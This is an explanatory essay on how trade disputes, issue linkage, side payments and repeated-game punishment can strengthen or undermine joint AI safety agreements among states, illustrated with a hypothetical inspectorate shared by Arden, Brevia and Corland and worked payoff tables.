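# Issue linkage and side bargains in joint AI safety agreements

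## Shared safety commitments and the disputes that can reach them

A shared safety commitment is a promise by several states or companies to do something, or refrain from something, for a safety goal that benefits all of them. Arms control treaties and pollution agreements are familiar examples. In artificial intelligence (AI), the parties are governments or frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models). The goal is to keep these models from causing accidents, helping people do serious harm or escaping human control. The parties also trade, compete for customers and argue over territory and computer chips, and a quarrel over one of those matters can lead a party to stop doing its part for safety. Scholars of international relations call such connections between subjects issue linkage.

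### A benefit for everyone, from contributions that each member controls

Economists call a good public when one party's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out of it. A stable climate is an example. An oil reserve fails both tests, ocean fish stocks fail the first, and a satellite network fails the second. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues conclude that much of AI safety is a public good in this sense, because once someone has worked out a better way to test or control a model, the protection tends to spread beyond the country or company that paid for it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that experts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, issued a statement in 2024 asking governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good.

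What goes into the effort is another matter. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, research money and specialist staff are scarce and that their owners can keep them from others. A member therefore cannot exclude a rival from the benefit of safety, but it can keep its own money and engineers at home, and that gives the contribution its value in a quarrel. The contributions a member might owe include:

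- money, such as a yearly payment towards a joint testing institute;
- staff, such as engineers whom a company lends to a common research project;
- information, such as a prompt report to the other members when a model behaves dangerously in a test;
- inspection access, such as opening a data centre to foreign inspectors during a training run, the long computation that produces a model;
- computing power, such as time on a member's chips for outside safety researchers;
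- restraint, such as not training a model above an agreed size until agreed safeguards are in place.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) outlines bodies that would depend on contributions like these. One is an AI Safety Project that would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing resources. Another is a governance organisation that would help set norms and might monitor whether members comply.

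The harm from one missing contribution depends on how the members produce the good. Blomquist and colleagues describe some safety work as an aggregate effort, in which the total matters, so a member that stops contributing leaves a gap about the size of its share. Other work depends on the weakest link, because unsafe development in any one place creates risk for all. One data centre closed to inspectors can then undo much of what the open ones achieve. Still other work depends on a single best shot, a research breakthrough that everyone can then use, so losing a leading laboratory does far more harm than losing several minor ones. Inspection seems closest to the weakest-link case, so withdrawing inspection access is unusually damaging.

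In a hypothetical example, three states, Arden, Brevia and Corland, set up a joint inspectorate for large AI training runs. Each state pays a third of the budget, lends inspectors, and gives the inspectorate access to its data centres. Two years later, Arden puts a heavy tariff on Brevia's steel for reasons unrelated to AI, and Brevia badly wants it removed.

### Linkage, side payments and side bargains

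Issue linkage means making conduct or agreement on one issue depend on conduct or agreement on another. The literature uses the term in two ways. In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) uses it for cases where a state's action on one issue depends on what another state does in a different area, as Brevia's would if it tied inspections to steel. In *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, Poast (2013) uses it for discussing two or more issues together in order to settle them jointly, as when Arden and Brevia negotiate steel and inspection fees as one package.

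Linkage can serve both sides. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-publicised linkage proposals of their day looked like attempts by countries to extend bargaining or veto power from an area they dominated to other areas. They also showed that two states that each care more about a different issue can trade concessions and so reach agreements that neither issue would support alone.

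A side payment is something of value that one party gives another, outside the main terms, to win its consent or silence. It can be cash or, as Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay allow in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, any second policy matter that the parties can readily convert into money. A side bargain is a deal between some of the members, on a matter outside the shared commitment, that changes how they act under it. If Arden cuts its steel tariff and Brevia in return stops complaining about Arden's late reports to the inspectorate, they have struck a side bargain that Corland may never hear about.

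### Withholding and three things that resemble it

Withholding means holding back a contribution, openly or quietly, to gain a concession on another matter. Several other kinds of conduct look much the same from outside, because in each a member contributes less to the common effort than it owes.

| Conduct | What Brevia does | What Brevia wants | What would restore the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
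| Withholding | Delays the inspectors' visas and lets Arden know that steel is the reason | An end to the steel tariff | Arden gives way on steel, or Brevia gives up hope that it will |
| Free-riding | Stops paying because the other two will keep the inspectorate going | To save the money | A penalty larger than the saving |
| Secret cheating | Trains a large model at a site it has not declared | A lead in AI | Detection, with a penalty to follow |
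| Bargaining over shares | Refuses to pay a third because its economy is the smallest | A lower fee | A new division of the costs |

A free-rider makes no demand, so a free-riding Brevia would still not pay if Arden dropped the tariff tomorrow. A cheat has to hide what it is doing, whereas a member that withholds needs at least its target to notice, because an unnoticed threat has no effect. Even a member that officially blames the visa delay on a staff shortage needs Arden to be able to guess the real reason. A dispute over shares is about the agreement itself, and the members can settle it within the inspectorate without involving their trade ministries.

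In practice, motives are often mixed. A member that wanted to save money anyway may attach a demand to its refusal and see what it gets. Refusals to share information are the hardest to judge. Some safety methods, such as tools for interpreting what goes on inside a model, can also help to build stronger and riskier systems, which Blomquist and colleagues call a safety-capability paradox. A government that refuses to share such a method may fear for its security or may want a concession on steel, and its partners will struggle to tell which. Incident procedures and tests for harmful content are easier to separate from a model's capabilities, so a refusal to share those is more suspicious.

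### Why members are tempted even without a quarrel

To judge what a side dispute adds, one needs to know how strong the temptation to hold back is without one. The standard model of that temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor crime. If both keep silent, both get a light sentence. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

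A public good produces the same trap. Leaving Corland aside for now, suppose that each contribution to the inspectorate costs its giver 3 and benefits Arden and Brevia by 2 each. The first number in each cell is Arden's result and the second is Brevia's.

| | Brevia contributes | Brevia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden contributes** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Arden holds back** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A state always gains 1 by holding back, because it saves a cost of 3 and loses only the benefit of 2 from its own contribution. Yet both states are better off when both contribute, which gives them 1 each, than when neither does, which gives them 0. If Corland rejoins and all three contribute, each gets 3 × 2 − 3 = 3. If only one holds back, it gets 4 and the others get 1 each. The total gain from cooperation is larger with three states, but each can still gain 1 by holding back. Blomquist and colleagues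 see this dilemma in AI, where each state may hesitate to invest in safety for fear that its rivals will put the same resources into offensive systems or economic advantage.

Repetition can change the outcome, because states that expect to deal with one another again have to weigh what they gain by not contributing now against the cooperation they would lose later. Oye calls this effect the shadow of the future. If the later rounds matter enough to them, contributing becomes the better choice. They must also be able to tell who has held back, or they cannot withhold their own contributions in response.

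Retaliating in kind is awkward when the good is public. If Brevia stops paying for the inspectorate and Arden stops in response, Corland suffers although it has done nothing wrong, and the inspectorate may collapse. Game Theory 101's *Issue Linkage*, a short teaching page, gives this as the reason for tying public goods to other areas of cooperation. With linkage, Arden can punish Brevia through trade and keep paying for the inspectorate. Linkage can therefore protect a shared inspectorate as well as damage it.

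Oye cautions that in some conflicts, which he calls Deadlock, at least one party prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so no bargaining skill will produce an agreement. He advises analysts who see conflict to consider this explanation first. If Brevia leaves the inspectorate during a tariff dispute, the dispute may have caused the exit, or Brevia may have stopped wanting inspections and used the dispute as an excuse.

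### Three routes from a dispute to a weaker commitment

A dispute reaches a safety commitment most directly when one member withholds its cooperation. Brevia suspends inspections and offers to resume them when the steel tariff is removed. Its leverage depends on how much Arden values the inspections, so the threat is most effective against the member that takes the danger most seriously. Oye's account of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each most fears that neither will swerve, fits this case better than the prisoner's dilemma does. If the end of inspections is the worst outcome for both states, the one that convinces the other it will not yield gets what it wants. If each expects the other to yield, the inspections end even though neither state wanted that.

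A dispute can also damage a safety commitment without either state making a demand, if punishment spreads from one area to another. Suppose the steel tariff breaks a trade treaty and Brevia responds by ending all cooperation with Arden, including inspections. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, follows a classification by the economist Giovanni Maggi and calls punishment in one area for a violation in another "enforcement linkage". She distinguishes it from participation linkage, where the threat of sanctions in one area induces a state to join an agreement in another, and from negotiation linkage, where governments bargain over several issues at once. Enforcement linkage could defend the safety commitment, if Arden answered a breach of the inspection rules with a tariff, or undermine it, if Brevia answered a tariff by closing its data centres to inspectors. Similarly,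 *Linkage Politics* (1994) argues that when a defection in either domestic or international politics can trigger a breakdown in the other, the link may reinforce cooperation in both, but under some conditions governments do better to cut it.

The third route is a private deal in which one member tolerates another's breach in return for a concession elsewhere, so a contribution may be missing without any open quarrel. Suppose Arden learns that Brevia has trained a large model without admitting the inspectors. Brevia offers to accept the steel tariff if Arden keeps quiet, and Arden agrees. A similar bargain has been made in trade, though over a public breach. In 2008 the World Trade Organization's dispute body ruled that American cotton subsidies broke the United States' obligations and had unfairly hurt Brazilian exports. The United States kept the subsidies and, as Kennard and colleagues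 recount, agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year for the right to do so. They present this as efficient bargaining, while noting that trade experts have roundly criticised it. The difficulty for a safety commitment is that the harm also reaches members outside the deal, such as Corland, which bears the risk from Brevia's uninspected model and has received nothing for it.

### More dangerous than ordinary cheating?

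Ordinary cheating means breaching an agreement to gain from the breach itself, such as by saving money or building a stronger model sooner. Disputes over other matters could also undermine AI safety agreements if a party withholds safety cooperation as leverage, retaliation spreads to the safety agreement, or a party overlooks a breach in exchange for concessions elsewhere. The question is whether such disputes threaten these agreements more than ordinary cheating does.

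A state with no wish to cheat on a safety agreement may still have a reason to withhold its contribution, if doing so could win it a concession in another dispute. In the payoff table, a state is tempted to cheat only because its own benefit from contributing is 2 and its cost is 3. If the benefit were 4, the temptation would vanish, because each state would gain 1 by contributing even if the others did nothing. Blomquist and colleagues, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, think that great powers may be in this position with some public goods and supply them out of self-interest. But suppose that ending the steel tariff is worth 5 to Brevia, and that Brevia sees an even chance of achieving this by suspending inspections. The suspension then brings an expected gain of 2.5 at a cost of 1, before counting any retaliation. This is a practical concern because the states with the most advanced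 AI are also, as Blomquist and colleagues observe, strategic competitors, and so have plenty to quarrel about.

However, a member that withholds cooperation has to let someone notice, and it wants a settlement that would let it resume. A member that trains a model in secret wants neither notice nor a settlement, and can continue until someone finds out. Paying a member to stay silent about a breach is in this respect closer to secret cheating than to withholding, and it is also harmful because that member could have raised the alarm. The comparison therefore depends on how often each kind of breach occurs, how much of the common effort it removes, and how soon the other members can discover and correct it.

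## Side payments: buying participation and buying tolerance of a breach

A side payment can persuade a reluctant state to join a safety agreement, or persuade a member to tolerate another member's breach. The two are economically similar, because in each case one party gives up something of value to change what another does. But only a payment for participation adds a contribution to the common effort, since a payment for tolerance allows a member to withhold one.

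### Two deals that fail alone and pass together

Suppose Arden wants to inspect Brevia's data centres, and Brevia wants time on Arden's advanced chips. In arbitrary units, the inspections would benefit Arden by 5 and harm Brevia by 2 through disruption and exposed secrets. The compute access would benefit Brevia by 4 and harm Arden by 1.

| Agreement | Arden | Brevia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | +5 | −2 | +3 |
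| Compute access only | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| Both | +4 | +2 | +6 |

Brevia would reject a treaty on inspections alone, and Arden would reject one on compute alone. A treaty that includes both leaves Arden ahead by 4 and Brevia by 2, so both have a reason to sign. Tollison and Willett described this kind of trade, drawing on the economic theory of exchange.

Such a package takes the place of a cash payment. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022), a master's thesis that reviews the research on linkage, describes Tollison and Willett's packages as a way to resolve disputes over who gains what when states cannot make side payments. If Arden could pay Brevia 3 in cash for the inspections, Arden would gain 2 overall and Brevia 1, and the deal would not need to include chips. Cash is simpler, but a legislature may find a payment to a rival government harder to approve than a technology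 partnership.

Adding an issue does not always help. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) uses a range of international cases to examine what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. A new issue can create room for an agreement, as the chips do here. It can also let one party use its power to take a one-sided gain, or leave no room for agreement. Suppose Brevia also demands an end to the steel tariff, and that Arden would lose 3 and Brevia would gain 2 from ending it. The three-part package gives Arden 1 and Brevia 4. Arden still gains by signing, but the two states together now get 5 instead of 6, and Brevia has used Arden's wish for inspections to get a concession on steel. If Arden would lose 5 from ending the tariff, the package would leave it at −1, and there would be no agreement unless Brevia dropped the demand.

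Sebenius applied the same analysis to adding parties. In one of his examples, a business owner cannot find a buyer because the only person interested is more cautious than the owner and discounts the uncertain profits more heavily. Suppose the business is worth 100 on average, the owner wants 90, and the buyer will offer at most 84. Under Sebenius's assumptions, two such buyers who split the business would together deduct 8 for risk instead of 16, so they could offer up to 92 and the sale could go ahead. Similarly, several states could share the cost of a compute offer whose safety benefit is uncertain, even if none of them would finance it alone.

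### What happens when one half of the package stops

Once the treaty is running, Arden would get 5 instead of 4 if it stopped supplying compute and the inspections continued. Brevia would then get −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets without an agreement, so it would have good reason to end the inspections. If Arden expects this, it will keep supplying compute, because stopping would save it 1 but lose it inspections worth 5.

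The package is therefore self-enforcing as long as the compute costs Arden less than 5. But that cost can change for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a chip shortage, a new export law or a change of government. If it rises from 1 to 6, the whole package is worth −1 to Arden, so Arden withdraws and the inspections end, even though they are as useful as before and Brevia has done nothing wrong. By paying for inspections with chips, the two states have made the inspections depend on the chip market. Corland also loses the safety it gained from the inspections, though it had no part in the exchange.

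The outcome depends on the exit clause. Vaaßen builds on a model by Van Long and colleagues in which a state cannot leave only part of a pooled agreement, even if that part turns out badly. This rule protects Brevia from being stuck at −2, because Arden cannot keep the inspections and drop the compute. It also means that a bad enough shock to either half ends both. With two separate agreements, which this literature calls ringfencing, a shock to one would leave the other in place. In this example, though, Brevia would not sign a separate inspection treaty without some other payment, such as the 3 in cash.

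Packages are also harder to negotiate, which Tollison and Willett saw as the limit of their own idea. Vaaßen reports that they stressed how much effort linkage takes, and so how unattractive it becomes, when many parties take part or each party represents many interests. Vaaßen also cites an example from the trade scholars Horn and Mavroidis. If a trade agreement and an environmental agreement each involve four possible combinations of strategies, negotiating them together rather than separately raises the number to consider from eight to sixteen. Officials who understand inspections may also know little about chip supply, and Vaaßen notes that such gaps in knowledge can make talks more likely to break down.

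According to Vaaßen, states keep issues apart far more often than most of the theory predicts. The usual explanation is transaction costs, although the economist Giovanni Maggi notes that the argument about rising contracting costs still needs empirical testing. If that argument is right, a swap of compute for inspections is much more plausible between two states than among the dozens that might join a global safety treaty.

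### Evidence from European alliances

Few scholars have measured whether linkage works. Vaaßen, again following Maggi, attributes this to a lack of large samples and the difficulty of identifying linkage in practice. Poast's work on military alliances is one exception.

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) tests whether offering trade cooperation made agreement more likely in European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. The existing database of alliance treaties covered only successful talks, so Poast added data on failed ones. Without them, he could not have told whether such offers affected the chance of a treaty. He then used matching, a statistical method, to compare negotiations in which a state offered trade cooperation with otherwise similar negotiations in which no state did. His doctoral dissertation estimates that adding an economic dimension to the talks raised the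 probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

This is a large effect, but it does not hold for every period. Poast found that trade offers had no positive effect in negotiations from 1815 to 1859. His unit of analysis was the whole group of negotiating states, which he called a k-ad. Many studies of international relations instead split a negotiation among several states into pairs, which can make one event look like many.

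A safety agreement also has to survive disputes that arise after it is signed. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied alliances with buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. Buffer states are likely targets for invasion, so other countries hesitate to promise them protection and are tempted to abandon them. Those whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than buffer states in other alliances. Third parties also attacked them less often, and their allies committed fewer opportunistic violations.

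These results count against the idea that linkage generally makes commitments fragile. The alliances with trade terms held up better, even though one might expect trade quarrels to weaken them. Poast's inference that linkage should be useful in nearly any context if it helps buffer states seems too strong. An alliance with a buffer state is hard to keep because honouring it may mean fighting a war, but everyone can see whether the ally came to its defence. A safety agreement may be hard to keep because nobody can see whether a member has trained a model in secret, and trade terms don't make secret training visible.

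Such a comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of the trade offer from the reasons for making it. Diplomats may have offered trade terms mainly when they already expected to succeed, and governments that traded heavily with a buffer state may have wanted to protect it anyway. Matching removes such differences only if the researcher has measured them. Mebane and Poast (2013), in *Causal Inference without Ignorability*, addressed cases where some differences may be unmeasured. They built on a technique by the economist Francesca Molinari, which gives a range of possible effects that researchers can narrow by adding assumptions, such as that the effect is never negative. They added a way to check how much the conclusions depend on these assumptions. This check matters for linkage because Sebenius had already explained how an extra issue can destroy an agreement, so its effect could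 be negative.

War planning may be one unmeasured cause. It is central to whether states reach agreement in Poast's later book on alliance negotiations, which is discussed in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security studies. States with compatible war plans might be more likely both to discuss trade and to sign. If so, some of the 36 points would be due to the war plans. The direction of the effect is still believable because it fits the theory and appears in two different tests, but its size is a poor guide to what an offer of chips would achieve in talks about AI.

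### Paying to keep a violation

Under the cotton settlement, by contrast, the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year, which let a violation continue. Kennard and colleagues use the settlement to illustrate an argument by the economist Ronald Coase.

If a factory's smoke harms a laundry next door, and the two owners can bargain cheaply over clearly defined rights, they will reach the outcome with the greatest combined value. If clean air is worth more to the laundry than smoke is to the factory, the smoke stops. Otherwise, the factory pays to continue. Kennard and colleagues point out that the parties must be able to compensate each other for this to work, a condition that scholars of international cooperation had overlooked.

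The model has two states. One proposes a policy and a payment, and the other accepts or refuses. To apply this to cotton with invented numbers, let x be the level of U.S. subsidies that Brazil agrees to tolerate. This level is worth 4√x to the United States and costs Brazil x². If the talks fail, the United States gets 2, and Brazil does worse than under any of the deals below.

Without payments, Brazil tolerates just enough subsidy to keep the United States from walking away. This means 4√x = 2, so x = 1/4, and the combined value is 2 − 1/16, or about 1.94. With payments, Brazil chooses the level at which a little more subsidy would be worth exactly as much to the United States as it would cost Brazil. The American benefit rises at a rate of 2/√x and the Brazilian cost at a rate of 2x, so x = 1. The subsidies are now worth 4 to the United States and cost Brazil 1. Brazil asks for a payment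 of 2, which leaves the United States with 2, as before, and Brazil with a gain of 1, for a combined value of 3.

If the United States had a stronger position and would get 3 if talks failed, the level of subsidies would still be 1 but the payment would fall to 1. Kennard and colleagues see it as an important result that, when states can pay each other, bargaining power determines how they split the gains but does not affect the policy.

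Payments can also fail to produce a deal. If one state does not know how much the other values a policy, it may make a demand that the other would accept only if it values the policy highly, and get nothing if it does not. Kennard and colleagues also find that when a state's alternatives to a deal are private information, allowing payments sometimes makes failure more likely. A state that gives up little by making policy concessions may offer generous ones when it has nothing else to offer, but the option of paying can lead it to offer less. Payments can offset a moderate shift in power, but a large shift may require more than the state can afford. This matters for AI because a state's bargaining position can change a great deal from one generation of models to the next.

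Such settlements may be uncommon. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, whom Kennard and colleagues cite, asks in the title of one article why there is not more "efficient breach" at the World Trade Organization, so he evidently thought it rare. The cotton deal shows that governments will make this kind of bargain openly and for a large sum, but not that they do so often.

### Who pays when the broken rule is a safety rule

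Kennard and colleagues' model contains only two states, so a bargain counts as efficient if it is best for those two. The cotton deal also affected others. Pelc attacked it in the *Washington Post* in 2014, under a headline that listed the losers as the World Trade Organization, poor countries and American taxpayers. A subsidy that hurts Brazilian exporters probably hurts other cotton exporters too, and the payment to Brazil did nothing for them.

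When one party buys another's tolerance of a breach of a safety rule, most of the harm can fall on parties outside the bargain. Suppose Brevia wants to train a large model without admitting the inspectors. The model is worth 4 to Brevia, and the added risk harms Arden by 2 and Corland by 3. Brevia buys Arden's silence with a concession on steel, from which Brevia loses 3 and Arden gains 3.

| | Brevia | Arden | Corland | Total |
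|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninspected model, no concession | +4 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Uninspected model, concession to Arden | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Arden and Brevia both gain from the bargain, and for the two of them it is as efficient as the cotton deal. But once Corland's loss is counted, the bargain leaves the world worse off by 1. If Corland also had to consent, Brevia would need to pay at least 5 in total for something worth 4, so it would not go ahead. Coase's argument therefore supports the bargain only if everyone who bears the risk can take part. For a dangerous AI model, that could mean most of the world's population, which neither Arden nor Corland represents.

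The price of tolerance therefore depends on who has the right to object. If only the member that discovers a breach can bring a complaint, that member can sell its silence. If any member can complain, and all of them see the inspectors' reports, the violator has to pay all of them, and the total price comes closer to the full harm.

Letting members pay to breach still has some merit. A government under strong domestic pressure might otherwise ignore a ruling or leave the agreement, and a yearly bill at least gives it a reason to reconsider. Kennard and colleagues cite research on economic agreements that include such provisions. A safety agreement could likewise charge for a minor lapse, such as a late report, and put the money into the common budget instead of one member's treasury. The idea is much less attractive for serious breaches, because money may not remedy a severe accident and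 a member cannot reliably take back a model once others have copied it. In the cotton case, by contrast, the United States could in principle fully compensate a farmer harmed by its subsidies, and it could end the subsidies later.

### Offers of compute, model access and revenue

Proposals for AI treaties already include payments for participation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. According to the review, the main reason to join would be to reduce risk, but researchers have suggested several other incentives.

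Some proposals would create an international laboratory in which members pool money and talent to develop AI. Others would distribute AI resources and technology to states that are not at the forefront of development, an approach the literature calls benefit-sharing. This might mean providing computing time, access to advanced models or a share of the revenue. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Dennis and others suggesting that benefit-sharing could also appeal to the leading states, since it might increase their share of the world market.

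Trade is the other inducement. A 2023 proposal by Trager and others would have an international organisation certify states that meet agreed AI standards, and would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A state outside the agreement would lose customers and suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues think this could be a powerful incentive if the United States and China adopted it. They consider both trade and benefit-sharing more promising than joint research, but the provisions they list for their own proposed treaty include neither.

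The case for using trade rests partly on a study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties had been more effective when they concerned trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. But trade treaties may work because their members want trade, so attaching trade terms to an AI treaty might not make its safety terms work. Climate policy offers a closer comparison. Vaaßen describes calculations by the economist William Nordhaus in which small tariffs on outsiders were enough to hold together a large coalition for cutting emissions, while no efficient coalition was stable without them. However, these results come from a calibrated model and don't show how such tariffs would affect cooperation on trade.

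Benefit-sharing also seems to target the wrong states, at least for now. Scholefield and colleagues argue that an effective treaty would need the United States and China, and offers of compute and models mainly attract countries that have little of either. Bringing those countries in still has some value, because a developer could otherwise avoid the rules by moving to a state outside the treaty. It does much less to secure agreement between the United States and China, which would want quite different things from each other.

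The form of the payment also affects how easily an agreement can be verified and enforced. Scholefield and colleagues explain that regulators can use computing power to check compliance partly because its supply chain is concentrated, and they warn that verification may become harder if access to it spreads. A treaty that rewarded members with chips could therefore make itself harder to verify. Remote access to a data centre avoids much of this problem, since the owner can record how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off. A copy of a model cannot be taken back if the recipient breaks the agreement, and it may increase the recipient's dangerous capabilities.

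The power to cut off a benefit is useful for enforcing safety terms, but a supplier could suspend computing time over a tariff as easily as over a blocked inspection. Recipients can also withhold what they contribute to seek better terms, as Indonesia did when it held back influenza virus samples and demanded better access to vaccines. If outsiders see that reluctant states receive the best offers, they have a reason to delay joining. Scholefield and colleagues note that benefit-sharing has purposes beyond attracting signatories. If a poor country's hospitals come to rely on shared AI systems, suspending access over a treaty breach would punish patients for their government's decision.

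The prospect of a larger market share, which Dennis and others give as a reason for leading states to share benefits, has a mixed effect on enforcement. If supplying compute in the earlier package of inspections and compute earned Arden a profit of 1 instead of costing it 1, Arden would no longer be tempted to stop supplying, which was the weak point in the original package. But Arden would now lose money by cutting Brevia off, so if Brevia started turning inspectors away from a few of its data centres, Arden would have a commercial reason to say nothing.

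## Repeated interaction and punishment across issues

No court can order a state to keep its data centres open to inspectors, so the members of a safety agreement have to enforce it themselves, usually by threatening to stop something a violator values. The shadow of the future that Oye described can be written as a formula that shows when such a threat is strong enough.

### The condition for cooperation

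Suppose Arden and Brevia decide every year whether to contribute to the inspectorate. While both contribute, each receives R a year. A state that stops receives a larger amount, T, for one year, until the other notices and stops too. From then on each receives only P. Game theorists call this policy of cooperating until the first breach and never again a grim trigger. It is the harshest response available in this game, so it gives an upper limit on what threats to stop cooperating can achieve.

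A loss next year counts for less than the same loss today. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much less, and it includes the chance that there will be a next year at all. A loss of 1 in every future year is worth d + d² + d³ + … today, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Let g be the one-time gain from a breach, T − R, and let l be the loss in each later year, R − P. A state does at least as well by contributing if

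g ≤ d/(1 − d) × l

A yearly loss counts as 1.5 times its annual amount when the discount factor d is 0.6, and 9 times when d is 0.9. By the same condition, cooperation can last only if d is at least g/(g + l), where g is the one-time gain from defecting and l is the yearly loss that follows. In the two-state inspectorate, holding back brings a gain of 1 and then a loss of 1 a year, so d must be at least 0.5.

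Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to contribute nothing, neither gains by contributing alone, however patient they are.

### Using trade to support safety

Suppose d is 0.6 and a breach of the safety agreement is tempting. A state that trained a model in secret would gain 4, then lose only 1 a year from the end of safety cooperation. The two states also have a trade agreement. A state that breached it would gain 1, then lose 3 a year.

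| | Gain from breach | Yearly loss | Loss valued today | Result at d = 0.6 | Lowest d that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | Fails | 0.80 |
| Trade alone | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | Holds | 0.25 |
| Both, linked | 5 | 4 | 6 | Both hold | 0.56 |

In the linked version, a breach of either agreement ends both. A state that expects to lose both has no reason to breach only one, so it weighs the total gains from breaching both, which are 5, against the total losses, which are 6. Both agreements hold because the losses are larger. The trade agreement's surplus of 3.5 more than covers the safety agreement's shortfall of 2.5.

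Economists first worked out this logic for companies. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked how much cooperation firms can sustain when they compete in several markets. If two firms can easily keep prices high in one market, they can use the threat of a price war there to keep prices high in another where each is tempted to undercut. This cooperation harms customers, but the firms face the same incentives as parties to a treaty.

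This usually works only if the two issues differ. If Arden and Brevia linked two agreements with identical gains and losses, they would double both sides of the condition, which would make it no easier to meet. In *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* (1999), the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo found an exception for firms that value each extra unit of profit less than the one before. Linking helps these firms even when the markets are identical, because the second of two gains from cheating adds less than the first, while losing both markets hurts more than twice as much as losing one. A government may be in a similar position if it could survive a trade war or a security crisis but not both at once.

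In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann applied the idea to governments. In her account, a credibility surplus at one level of politics can offset a deficit at another. For example, a government that voters would punish for breaking its word abroad can make more believable promises to foreign partners. She also considers "player linkage", in which a third party punishes a breach that was not directed at it. If Corland also cut its trade with Brevia after Brevia broke its word to Arden, Brevia would have more to lose, and Arden would not bear the whole cost of the punishment.

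### How linked agreements fail together

With the same gains and losses, linking the agreements can make both fail if the discount factor is lower. At d = 0.5, the discounted future losses add up to one year's loss. Trade alone still holds, because cheating gains 1 and loses 3, but the linked agreements fail, because cheating on both gains 5 and loses 4. This happens whenever d is between 0.25 and 0.56. In that range, the states could have kept the trade agreement by not linking it to safety. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) observe in *Multigame contact and cooperation* that a casual reader of the earlier theory might miss this possibility.

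Michael McGinnis's *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (1986) showed that states with several continuing disputes can cooperate on issues where cooperation would make no sense alone. But he warned that linked cooperation is often very brittle. Adding or removing an issue can break the whole arrangement, and his numerical examples were sensitive to small changes in the payoffs.

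The helpful case above shows this at d = 0.6. If the states remove trade from the link by settling it separately, the safety agreement fails. If they add a third issue with a gain of 3 and a yearly loss of 1, the total gain becomes 8 and the total loss 7.5, so all three fail. If trade becomes less valuable, so that the yearly loss from ending it falls from 3 to 2, the total gain of 5 exceeds the total loss of 4.5. Two states that gradually reduce their dependence on each other's goods could therefore undermine their safety agreement without changing its terms.

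A link can also endanger a safety agreement that would hold without it. Suppose that d is still 0.6, and that breaking either the safety agreement or the trade agreement brings a gain of 1 and a yearly loss of 1. Each agreement holds by itself, because the discounted future losses total 1.5, which is more than the gain. Then an election or a recession raises the gain from breaking the trade agreement to 3.

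| After the shock | Gain from breach | Loss valued today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 1 | 1.5 | Holds |
| Trade alone | 3 | 1.5 | Fails |
| Both, linked | 4 | 3 | Both fail |

Because the agreements are linked, the states lose their inspections as well as their trade agreement, even though neither is more tempted to cheat on safety than before. Without the link, they would have kept the inspections. A single year of high temptation is enough to cause this, because a state compares what it can gain that year with everything it would lose later.

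Whether the link helps depends on the size of the shock. Without the link, the trade agreement survives as long as the gain from breaking it is no more than 1.5. With the link, both agreements survive up to a gain of 2. A shock that raises the gain to 1.8 would therefore end an unlinked trade agreement, while a linked one would survive and the inspections would continue. Above 2, the trade agreement ends with or without the link, and the link ends the inspections too.

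A larger reserve can absorb larger shocks. If the two states linked four such agreements, a shock that raised one gain to 3 would bring the total gain to 6, which the total loss of 6 would just offset. But this works only if the gains from the other three don't rise too. States that quarrel over tariffs often quarrel over chips and territory at the same time, and a second shock of the same size would end all four agreements.

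### Dropping the link in time

Once the trade shock arrives, Arden and Brevia would both do better to cut the link and save the inspections. Montez and colleagues point out that rational players can separate two issues whenever linking them leads to bad results. If states always did so, linkage could only help.

A government that plans to breach a trade agreement, and expects its partner to retaliate on both trade and inspections, will breach both agreements at the same time. To prevent this, the partner has to promise before the trade breach that it will not retaliate on inspections, and the government has to believe it. This is difficult if the breach comes as a surprise, or if politicians have spent years telling voters that if one agreement ends, the other will too.

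A reputation for cutting links easily can also hurt a state. In the helpful case, the threat to end trade stops Brevia from training a model in secret. But Arden would also lose 3 a year if trade ended, so after a breach it would gain by accepting a proposal from Brevia to resume trade without restoring the safety agreement. Suppose Brevia thinks there is a one in four chance that Arden would accept. If Brevia breaches both agreements, its expected loss is then 1 a year from safety and 2.25 a year from trade. These losses are worth about 4.9 today, slightly less than the gain of 5, so the threat no longer deters Brevia.

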